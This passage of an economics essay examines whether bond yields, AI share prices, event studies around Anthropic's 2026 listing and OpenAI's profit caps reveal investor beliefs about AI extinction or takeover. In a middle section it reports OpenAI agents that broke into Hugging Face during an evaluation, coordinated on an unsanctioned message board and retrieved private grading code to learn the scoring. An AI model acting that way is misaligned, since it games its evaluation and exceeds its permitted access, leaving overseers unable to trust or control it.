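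Hardly anyone in the bond market explains the rise that way. Robertson's sources point mainly to borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of national output. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that investors might expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, but considered inflation and government deficits more important (The News International, 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). Borrowing to pay for data centres raises interest rates whether or not anyone worries about surviving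 AI, so the rise is poor evidence about δ.

Investment spending is another possible source of evidence about investors' beliefs. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a model of rare booms, which mirrors the rare-disaster theory, to estimate how large a boom would justify current spending. It starts from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025, which forecasters expected roughly to double in 2026. This approach avoids some of the problems with interest rates, but it too provides evidence mainly about growth, because a company that builds data centres for a boom will profit only if people survive, and after an extinction it would own nothing of value whether or not it had built them.

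### What growth is worth against extinction

A share price also leaves out how bad extinction would be. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, so a large enough boom can make up for a real chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and the first doubling delivers half of what unlimited consumption could add, so further growth soon stops being worth much risk.

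In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar result for a planner acting on behalf of humanity. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger and might refuse to develop transformative AI at all if some of the danger remained. Only unlimited gains from consumption reverse that result.

Market prices can't show how bad investors think extinction would be. Two investors might both put the risk of extinction at 1% a year. One thinks the death of everyone, and the loss of all the people who might have lived later, would be incomparably worse than losing her savings. The other cares only about his own money. If they are alike in other ways, both want about one extra percentage point of interest, because the formula for interest rates includes the chance that a dollar becomes useless but not the other losses from extinction.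 At best, a bond yield could reveal how likely investors think extinction is.

### Buying AI shares as insurance against AI

Investors' desire for protection against AI can also push AI share prices up. Someone who expects AI to take her job might buy shares in the companies that would replace her, to offset some of her loss if it happens. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, turns this idea into a model of share prices. He builds on earlier work by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas about innovations that enrich newcomers at the expense of existing investors.

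In the model, ordinary households trade in the stock market and set its prices, while AI owners hold private stakes in AI companies, such as founders' shares, which households can't buy. Total consumption grows by 2% in a normal year. Each year there is a small chance, p, of a singularity, a sudden leap in what AI can produce. If one occurs, total consumption jumps by a further 50%, but the households' share of it halves, so they end up with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what they would otherwise have had.

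Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar after a singularity is worth about 3.2 times as much as in an ordinary year (0.75^(−4)). Dividends from AI shares also become 3.2 times as large after a singularity, because their part of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% while the total grows by half. Dividends from other shares grow by only 20%, because their part of the total shrinks. Some singularities kill everyone, in which case no share pays anything.

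Chen reports the results as price-dividend ratios (a share's price divided by its yearly dividend). With no chance of a singularity, the ratio in his model is about 9.5 for every share.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, none fatal | Other shares, none fatal | AI shares, 20% fatal | Other shares, 20% fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
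| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3. Both kinds of share are worth more than they would be without this danger, because households want any asset that will pay them after a singularity. If Chen is right, AI shares are expensive partly because people fear losing their livelihoods to AI, and their price would rise if that fear grew.

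The insurance is valuable because households can't buy the private stakes that would protect them better. Chen argues that if they could, most of the gap between the two kinds of share would disappear. He finished this version in July 2026, four months before Anthropic's IPO partly opened one of the largest private stakes to public investors. In his model, more such listings should narrow the gap, although households still can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet.

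Fatal singularities lower both ratios, and they lower the ratio for AI shares more. This doesn't contradict Andrews and Farboodi's proof, because Chen keeps the total chance of a singularity fixed. When 20% of singularities become fatal, there are fewer survivable ones, in which AI shares pay so well, and the gap shrinks mainly for this reason. A separate calculation with his equations keeps the 1% chance of a survivable singularity and adds an unrelated 0.2% yearly chance of extinction, say from an asteroid. The ratio for AI shares then falls only from 26.5 to about 25.4, and the ratio for other shares from 13.3 to about 12.9, so the ratio for AI shares is still almost exactly twice that of the others.

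AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote all of Chen's paper except the preface and most of one appendix, and Chen corrected a handful of their errors by hand. Proposition 3 holds that households who can't insure themselves may block AI development even when it would benefit society as a whole. Chen says this is wrong as stated, because it is true only if the model leaves out extinction.

He also says that the paper's treatment of extinction is rough. It sets consumption after extinction to zero, but he would rather leave it undefined. Taken literally, zero consumption would make an extra dollar infinitely valuable, and this causes no trouble in the model only because no share pays anything after extinction. In the section that contains Proposition 3, the model's formula for well-being gives every living household a negative score when γ is above 1, and the paper gives extinction a score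 of zero, so extinction counts as better than being alive.

These faults don't undermine the ratios in the table, which follow from the pricing equations in Chen's appendix. But the ratios depend heavily on the size of the singularity. In one of his examples, total consumption rises tenfold and households keep only a twentieth of their former share of it. They want the insurance so badly that no finite price for AI shares is high enough, unless the government promises to tax AI owners and pass on the proceeds. The model shows which way a price would move and why, but it is much less useful for estimating the chance of a singularity.

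### If the shares stop paying

In Chen's model, a singularity either kills everyone or leaves AI companies paying their public shareholders at more than three times the earlier rate. The model has no outcome in which people survive but the shareholders get nothing. Yet someone who asks whether a valuation assumes control is asking whether these companies would still answer to their owners after a singularity.

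Growiec and Prettner treat takeover without immediate extinction as a serious possibility, and they expect any takeover to be irreversible. People might hand over decisions to AI systems step by step because those who don't would lose out to competitors, or a system might take control to pursue its own aims. Survivors might still have homes, food and even money, but their shares might no longer give them any say over the AI systems or any part of what those systems produced.

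It is simple to add this outcome to the model. The calculation that follows is new and does not appear in Chen's paper. Let λ be the chance that the first singularity voids the shareholders' claims, with no fatal singularities and everything else as Chen has it. Write v₀ for the price-dividend ratio of AI shares today and v₁ for the ratio after the first singularity. Today's ratio has to equal what the share is worth in a year's time, averaged over the two outcomes:

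v₀ = k(1−p)(v₀+1) + k·p·m·(1−λ)·Γ·(v₁+1)

The first part is an ordinary year, in which the holder receives a dividend and still owns a share worth v₀ times that dividend. The second part is a singularity. Here k = 0.9046 combines impatience with ordinary growth, p = 0.01 is the yearly chance of a singularity, m = 0.75^(−4) is the extra need for money afterwards, Γ = 3.2 is the jump in AI dividends, and v₁ = 19.5. Collecting the v₀ terms gives:

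v₀ = [k(1−p) + k·p·m·(1−λ)·Γ·(v₁+1)] / [1 − k(1−p)]

| Chance that the first singularity voids the shares (λ) | Price-dividend ratio of AI shares | Compared with other shares at 13.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 22.0 | 1.7 times |
| 50% | about 17.5 | 1.3 times |
| 74% | 13.3 | equal |
| 100% | 8.6 | 0.65 times |

Once λ passes about 74%, AI shares trade at a lower price-dividend ratio than other shares. At 100% they are worth 8.6 times their dividends, less than the 9.5 they would be worth if a singularity were impossible. The assumption matters so much because about two thirds of the 26.5 ratio comes from what the shares would pay after an event with a yearly chance of only 1%. An investor who used the earlier formula and treated a singularity as a 1% hazard of losing everything would value the shares about 10% lower. In Chen's model, the shares also lose the insurance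 value that made them expensive, and their price falls by 68%.

The calculation holds fixed some things that would probably change. If AI shares became worthless, households that own them would be poorer, so they would need money more and pay more for any asset that still paid out. Other companies' shares might also lose their value in a takeover, since a system that ignored Anthropic's shareholders would have no obvious reason to respect a railway's. The more kinds of property a takeover destroys, the more it resembles extinction for investors, and the less can be learned about it by comparing share prices.

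A low price for AI shares would also have several possible explanations. Chow and colleagues point out that a government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, which would void the shares while people kept full control of the technology. λ covers both that case and a takeover. Singularities that kill everyone can also produce much the same gap between AI shares and other shares. AI shares trade at 1.7 times the ratio of other shares when λ is 25%, and also when λ is zero and 20% of singularities kill everyone. The ratios themselves differ (22.0 and 13.3 in one case, 20.5 and 12.0 in the other), but using them to tell the two cases apart would require trusting every number in the model.

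Comparing two AI developers would avoid part of the problem, because worries about interest rates or asteroids would affect both companies' shares. If investors thought that only one company's shareholders would still be paid after a singularity, that company's shares should cost more per dollar of expected cash. Nobody can make a clean comparison yet, because Anthropic is the only American frontier developer with a market price of its own.

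Share prices can therefore, in principle, reflect the risk of a takeover that leaves survivors. An investor who expects one can sell AI shares and buy whatever she thinks people will still own and need afterwards, perhaps farmland. If enough investors do the same, AI shares will fall relative to those assets. An investor who expects extinction has nothing to buy instead, but she can save less and spend more while she is alive. The only effect on the market is a slightly higher interest rate, which a government deficit or a new data centre could equally have caused.

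## How prices moved on news about control

A share price reflects investors' views about growth, interest rates and danger, and outsiders can't separate them. A sudden change is easier to interpret. Long-run growth forecasts seldom change much overnight, so if a developer's shares drop 10% an hour after a report that its agents have escaped, the report is the likely cause. Investors received several pieces of news about control in 2026, and from November 19 Anthropic had a share price that could move on such news.

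### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a price moved around a piece of news beyond what the wider market explains. Economists first look at ordinary days, often a hundred or more, to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. They then subtract the move they would have expected on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its usual daily drift. Suppose β is 1.5 and α is zero. If the market falls 2% on the day of an accident and the share falls 7%, the market accounts for 3 points of the fall, and the abnormal return is −4%.

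Whether an abnormal return of −4% is unusual depends on how much the share normally moves. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2%, chance alone would produce a move that large on about one day in twenty. If the standard deviation is 5%, a fall of 4% is unremarkable.

The method needs unexpected news with a known date, because investors will already have traded on anything they saw coming. It also needs a traded price and a benchmark based on enough ordinary days.

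A price move after a single event is weak evidence, because other news can move the price on the same day. Averaging over many events helps because the effects of unrelated news partly cancel out. If daily price moves have a standard deviation of 5%, an economist would need about 25 similar accidents to detect an average fall of 2% with reasonable confidence.

### Four events without a share price

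On Friday, June 12, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable to give out information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). This is more a problem of misuse than of lost control. But the order showed investors that a government could force a developer to take its best product offline overnight, and a serious failure might hurt shareholders in the same way.

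Anthropic was still private, so the closest publicly traded stock was Amazon's. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic. But Amazon also sells rival models and, according to media accounts, took the finding to the White House. Its shares might have fallen because its stake was worth less, or risen because a competitor had suffered a setback.

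Anthropic's valuation is a rougher guide. It was higher at the November offer price than in the May funding round, so the company's growth outweighed any lasting damage from the June order.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This incident came closer to a true loss of control. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also reported that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. By the earlier definition, this was a contained incident, although California has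 since sued over it.

OpenAI has no share price either, and its listed backers' shares depend too little on its value to be a useful substitute. Microsoft, for example, was worth about $3.8 trillion in November. If its stake in OpenAI were worth $300 billion, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would take only 0.8% off Microsoft's, and Microsoft's shares can move that much on an ordinary day. OpenAI lowered the valuation it sought from private investors by about 11% during the autumn, but the slump in AI shares over the same period is enough to explain that.

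In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Such a resignation can be informative, because an employee may know things that outsiders don't and gives up a job to say them. But investors who had followed Amodei's public estimates had already heard the warning itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon repeated his concerns on Anthropic's first day of trading, at a protest of more than 100 people outside its San Francisco headquarters. The shares closed 17% above the offer price that day.

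Even if the shares had been trading when the S-1 came out on October 26, a change in their price would have been hard to interpret. The filing disclosed the company's revenue, losses and computing bills along with its warnings about catastrophe, and investors could have been reacting to any of them.

### The first days of trading

On November 19, Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price but 13% below their opening price, which Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) gives as $111.50. Banks often set an offer price low enough for the first buyers to profit, so the 17% gain is mostly evidence of how the banks priced the sale.

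The wider market fell by more than 2% that day. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned, and investors put the chance of an interest-rate rise in December at 94%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). On November 20 the Nasdaq Composite index lost 1,261 points and Anthropic's shares fell too, according to Venema's *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (2026). The shares dropped as low as $73.85 the following week before recovering.

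One piece of news about control drew little attention during these days. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model. It had waited more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported this on the first day of trading, along with the company's warning that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors.

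### The training delay of November 30

On Monday, November 30, Amodei published an essay saying that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to allow time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news at 9:07 a.m., 23 minutes before the market opened. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and described it as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also announced a trial rule that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, and called for laws to slow the whole industry.

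The shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, their highest close so far. 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that trading volume was 2.3 times the previous session's and that the company's value rose by $190 billion that day, to $1.42 trillion.

The market's gain accounts for some of that rise, but nobody can say how much, because Anthropic had traded for only six sessions, far too few to estimate β. The Nasdaq rose 1.45%, so if Anthropic normally moves in step with it, the abnormal return was about 14.4%. On the previous trading day, November 27, Anthropic had gained 10.98% while the Nasdaq gained 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). If that ratio of nearly five to one were typical, the market would account for about 7 points of Monday's rise, leaving about 9. Since the stock had just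 gained 11% in a general rally, the remaining 9 points could plausibly have had causes unrelated to the training delay.

The delay itself should have had only a small direct effect. At a discount rate of 10%, receiving all of Anthropic's future cash six weeks later would lower the company's value by about 1%, or $14 billion. The loss could be larger if rivals used the time to overtake it, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Either way the price should have fallen, and investors had known since the prospectus that a delay like this had happened.

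Investors may have rewarded caution, but the whole rise is hard to explain that way. In the earlier formula, with a gap of 4 points between the discount rate and growth, a 15.9% rise in value requires the gap to narrow by 0.55 points. If only the hazard rate changed, investors must have permanently cut their estimate of the yearly chance of losing everything by that much. This is more than Amodei's lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is 0.35% a year when spread over thirty years. Even the smaller abnormal return of 9% would require a cut of about 0.33 points. Six extra weeks of security work could hardly remove so much danger. Investors might have taken the delay as a sign of how Anthropic would behave for years to come, but they already knew it presented itself as the cautious developer.

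The delay may also have looked like a sign of market power, because a company that can wait must be confident of its lead. Investors might also have hoped that Amodei's proposed laws would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Other share prices that day give little support to this. If investors had expected the whole industry to slow down, chip companies should have fallen, but Broadcom rose 3.8% and Nvidia 1.4%. Alphabet, which owns Google and competes with Anthropic, rose 7.35%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) links that gain to an analysts' note praising one of Google's Gemini models. Alphabet also owns shares in Anthropic, so its price is an imperfect measure of how investors expected a rival to fare.

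The weekend's rumours about encryption explain the other price moves better than a training delay does. According to Nolan, people in the industry were saying that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims overblown. 정 reports that on the Monday, Reuters said Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Cybersecurity companies, which would have more protection to sell, rose sharply, with Cloudflare gaining 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) shows that companies tied to cryptocurrencies, which rely on encryption, fell on a day when most technology shares rose.

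A rebound may explain much of the rest. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes big AI shares recovering losses from one of the market's most volatile months in years. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic gained 34% in the week to December 2, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which sell computing power to AI developers, gained 23% and 18%. Measuring Anthropic against those two companies instead of the S&P 500 removes well over half of its weekly gain.

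The timing also makes the delay less likely to be the main cause. Investors had read about it before the market opened, but the opening price reflected less than half of the day's gain. The shares rose about another 8% by the close. Some investors may have taken hours to digest a 4,000-word essay, but bargain hunting and the encryption story could also have raised the price throughout the day.

The gain lasted. The shares rose about 4% on December 1 and closed at $111.78 on December 2. Investors evidently did not decide later that the delay was a costly mistake, though they may have disliked it and other news may have more than offset a small fall.

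### Weaknesses in cryptography

On November 30, Anthropic released four theoretical papers on the mathematics behind newer, quantum-resistant encryption. Cloudflare said they did not affect any system in use. On December 2, US security agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other companies called for a faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

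Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% on December 3 to another record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). That is a gain of about $121 from the previous close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), published three hours before trading ended, gives a gain of 7.1%. The security companies' closing prices come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks dominate December 3 session gainers, led by Zscaler's 14.2% surge* (2026). Coinbase is a cryptocurrency exchange, and Strategy is a company that holds large amounts of Bitcoin.

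| Share or index | November 30 | December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.9% | +8.3% |
| S&P 500 | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Cloudflare | +11.9% | +13.3% |
| CrowdStrike | +8.3% | +13.6% |
| Zscaler | +8.8% | +14.2% |
| Coinbase | −2.9% | −8.5% (midday) |
| Strategy | −2.5% | −13.9% (midday) |

Prices followed the same pattern on both days, and on December 3 there was no training delay that could also explain the moves. This strengthens the case that encryption news drove part of the rise on November 30. The moves also show that investors expected weaknesses in the old cryptography to hurt the people who relied on it and benefit the AI developer. Bitcoin's price fell 13.65% within 24 hours, while shares of the developer, whose AI could find such weaknesses, rose.

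The trading on December 3 is limited evidence because it covers only one day. Buyers also had other reasons to want Anthropic's shares, including the chance that the company would join the Nasdaq-100 index later in the month, which would oblige some funds to buy them. And although the ability to find a flaw in cryptography is dangerous, nobody suggested that the system had escaped its developer's control.

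Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Saturday, December 5, that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The stock exchanges were closed, so investors could not trade Anthropic's shares on the statement before Monday, December 7. Monday's price change will be a poor measure of how investors reacted to the news, because they learned the main point on Wednesday.

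### Danger and power in the same news

News that a system is hard to control is often also news that it is powerful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face disobeyed their developer, but they also showed they could organise an attack on a real company. A customer that wants to test its own defences might pay for that skill. After such an incident, investors may raise both their growth forecast and their hazard rate, and the price move shows only the net effect.

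With the same 4-point gap, shares would rise 15.9% if investors raised their growth forecast by 0.55 points and saw no new danger. They would rise by the same amount if investors raised that forecast by 1.05 points and their estimate of the hazard rate by 0.5 points. In the second case, investors would have bid the shares up even though they thought the chance of losing everything within thirty years had risen by as much as 14 percentage points.

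A cleaner test would need news about control that contained no new information about capability. Suppose a developer admitted that the monitoring on a model released six months earlier had been broken the whole time. Customers would already know what the model could do, so a fall in the share price would mostly reflect worry about control, lawsuits or the company's competence.

### Studies of model releases

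Academic event studies avoid the problem of single events by averaging over many, but so far they have used releases of new models, which are mainly news about capability. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because a government bond pays the same amount whatever happens to AI companies. Its yield is therefore a better guide to how investors value future money than a share price, which can rise simply because the company's profits look better.

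The study measured changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and repeated this with 30 days on each side. The long windows allow for leaks, since outside testers often see a model early. Many of the windows overlap, so the study used a regression that accounts for several releases affecting the same day. To judge whether chance could explain the results, it ran the same calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases.

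Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. With the 15-day windows, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. With the 30-day windows the figure is 13%, too high to rule out chance.

Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They did not clearly change around the other 13, after which forecasters expected it later. The main pattern kept its direction when Andrews and Farboodi left out any three releases, so its direction did not depend on the release of GPT-4, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shook bond markets. The pattern also held at long maturities when they used dates of central-bank meetings or inflation reports for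 comparison.

If new models had made investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. Taken at face value, the fall in yields means that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (doom or bliss) by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered the yearly growth they expected by about 0.05 percentage points. Extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because the price of ordinary government bonds also changed relative to inflation-protected bonds that pay on the same date. According to a proof in the paper, the chance of doom or bliss cancels out of that ratio.

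Adding up the effects makes the face-value reading implausible. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculated from an earlier version of the study that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together implied a fall of 3 percentage points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss. Investors would have had to start out believing that the chance was at least 3% a year, or about 60% over thirty years. Few people in the bond market talk as though they ever believed that. Kung and Paron with Lustig suggested instead that good news about AI makes government debt safer, which doesn't require any such belief.

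Björkegren's own study bears more directly on control. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run, for a total of 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. Over all 47, the change was close to zero. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but can't recall an open one once people have copied it. So if investors feared losing control, one would expect yields to rise around open releases, as they did.

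The rise around open releases would also be expected if companies borrowed more to build their own systems on free models, or if investors thought open models would spread the gains from AI more widely. Björkegren lists both kinds of explanation, and in some of his tests the rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the split Andrews and Farboodi found.

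Share prices also respond to releases, at least when researchers compare companies with one another. Andrews and Farboodi saw little lasting movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks companies by how closely their shares had followed AI over the previous 13 weeks. The most exposed shares outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points in the three days around 29 frontier releases, but by only about 0.3 points around 36 releases from less advanced developers. Investors seem to treat a more capable model as better news for companies tied to AI.

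Researchers could use the same release dates to study control. Developers often publish safety test results with a new model, so a study could compare releases that did well on alignment tests with similarly capable ones that did badly. If investors cared about the difference, the developer's shares should do worse after the bad results. The sample is still tiny because Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven days by December 4.

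## Profit caps, public-benefit duties and who can stop development

OpenAI put its expectations about the profits from advanced AI in writing long before any American frontier developer was publicly traded. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and came to believe that it needed billions of dollars for computing. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled and in which outsiders could buy a "capped-profit" stake. The announcement limited first-round investors' total return to 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could collect at most $1 billion (OpenAI, 2019). Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

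A cap of 100 times the original investment is generous. An investor who reached it after twenty years would have earned about 26% a year. OpenAI still expected the cap to matter, because it thought success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. It negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

OpenAI's mission took priority over investors' returns even below the cap. All investors and employees signed agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, ahead of their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including those about payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another developer that shared its values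 to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise, even if investors then got little or nothing.

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes a blunter warning from a later operating agreement. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The warning could apply even if people kept control of AI, because investors might be paid in full in a world so rich that the money hardly mattered. Andrews and Farboodi call this case "bliss".

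### When a cap changes what investors want

A profit cap matters only if AI earns vast sums and its owners can collect them. After an irreversible loss of control, investors would get nothing with or without a cap, and the nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap would be worthless. In the earlier three-outcome formula, a cap can lower V₁, the company's value if it keeps control, but it has little or no effect on the other two values. The multiple that investors negotiated with OpenAI in 2019 would matter only if the company succeeded and still answered to its owners.

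The cap could nonetheless affect whether OpenAI stayed in control of its systems, because it changed which risks were worth taking. Suppose the company can test its systems thoroughly and return 80 times the investment for certain. If it skips the tests, it has an even chance of keeping the systems under control and returning 300 times the investment, and otherwise it returns nothing. The table gives the average result for each strategy and for a second pair with smaller returns.

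| Strategy | Investors, no cap | Investors, 100-times cap | Nonprofit's excess under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 times for certain | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 300 times or nothing | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 times for certain | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 times or nothing | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Without a cap, investors who care only about the average return prefer to skip the tests, because skipping them is worth 150 and running them is worth 80. With the cap, they can collect only 100 if the gamble succeeds, so the gamble is worth 50 to them and they prefer the tests. The cap also raises the chance of success they would need before gambling from about 27% to 80%.

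In the second pair, even the winning return of 60 is below the 100-times cap, so the cap does nothing to discourage recklessness, and investors prefer the gamble with or without it. The cap is harder to reach when investors buy in at a high valuation. For someone who invested at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is now seeking, it would start to bind only when the company was worth $125 trillion, roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year.

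The nonprofit controlled the company and also owned the excess. As the last column of the table shows, it would get nothing from the thorough tests and an average of 100 from skipping them, so a board that cared only about the nonprofit's budget would have skipped them. The weakness in the design was that the cap gave the nonprofit this financial reason to be careless, even though it gave investors a reason to be careful. OpenAI relied on its directors' commitment to the mission to outweigh the nonprofit's financial incentive.

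### From caps to ordinary shares

The caps may have been loosening before OpenAI abolished them. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. Three such increases would raise a cap of 100 to 173. The gamble in the example would then be worth 86 to investors, and they would prefer it again.

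The caps were also close to costing early investors real money. An investor who bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, and whose stake was never diluted, would reach a 100-times cap at a valuation of $300 billion. By October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion, so the cap would have taken 40% of her paper gains. The cap could now limit the return on an ordinary, very successful investment, although it had once seemed relevant only if AI transformed the world.

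On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. An earlier plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware resisted it. The nonprofit kept control and became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

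Whether a 26% stake was a fair price for the profits above the caps depends on how likely OpenAI was to exceed them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a sale at fair value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. A buyer who thought OpenAI would probably lose control of its systems, or never become that profitable, would have offered far less for those profits.

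The Foundation kept some of its claim on the gains from extreme success through a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It will receive them if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which is equivalent to about 17% a year. OpenAI calls this stake "significant" but doesn't disclose its size. Like the Foundation's old claim on profits above the cap, the warrant is valuable only if the company becomes enormously profitable and still belongs to its shareholders.

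In the worked example, investors with ordinary shares again prefer the gamble, because it is worth 150 to them and careful testing is worth 80. The Foundation's incentives have improved, because it now owns part of every dollar of value and careful testing no longer leaves it with nothing. On money alone it would still prefer the gamble, but by a smaller margin than before.

### What Microsoft's contracts said about AGI

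OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft made Microsoft's commercial rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI, as Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company could refuse to license a technology if licensing it went against its mission. Under the terms that applied until the restructuring, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would then end.

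This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Press reports in December 2024 described a private agreement under which OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors could collect under their caps. A company can meet that threshold only if it controls its systems well enough to sell their work. A system that escaped on its first day might earn its owners nothing, even if it were more capable than any earlier system.

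The October 2025 agreement let an independent panel decide whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, so AGI would no longer cut it off from the technology. But OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue only until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, that confirmation would have ended payments of $10 billion a year to Microsoft.

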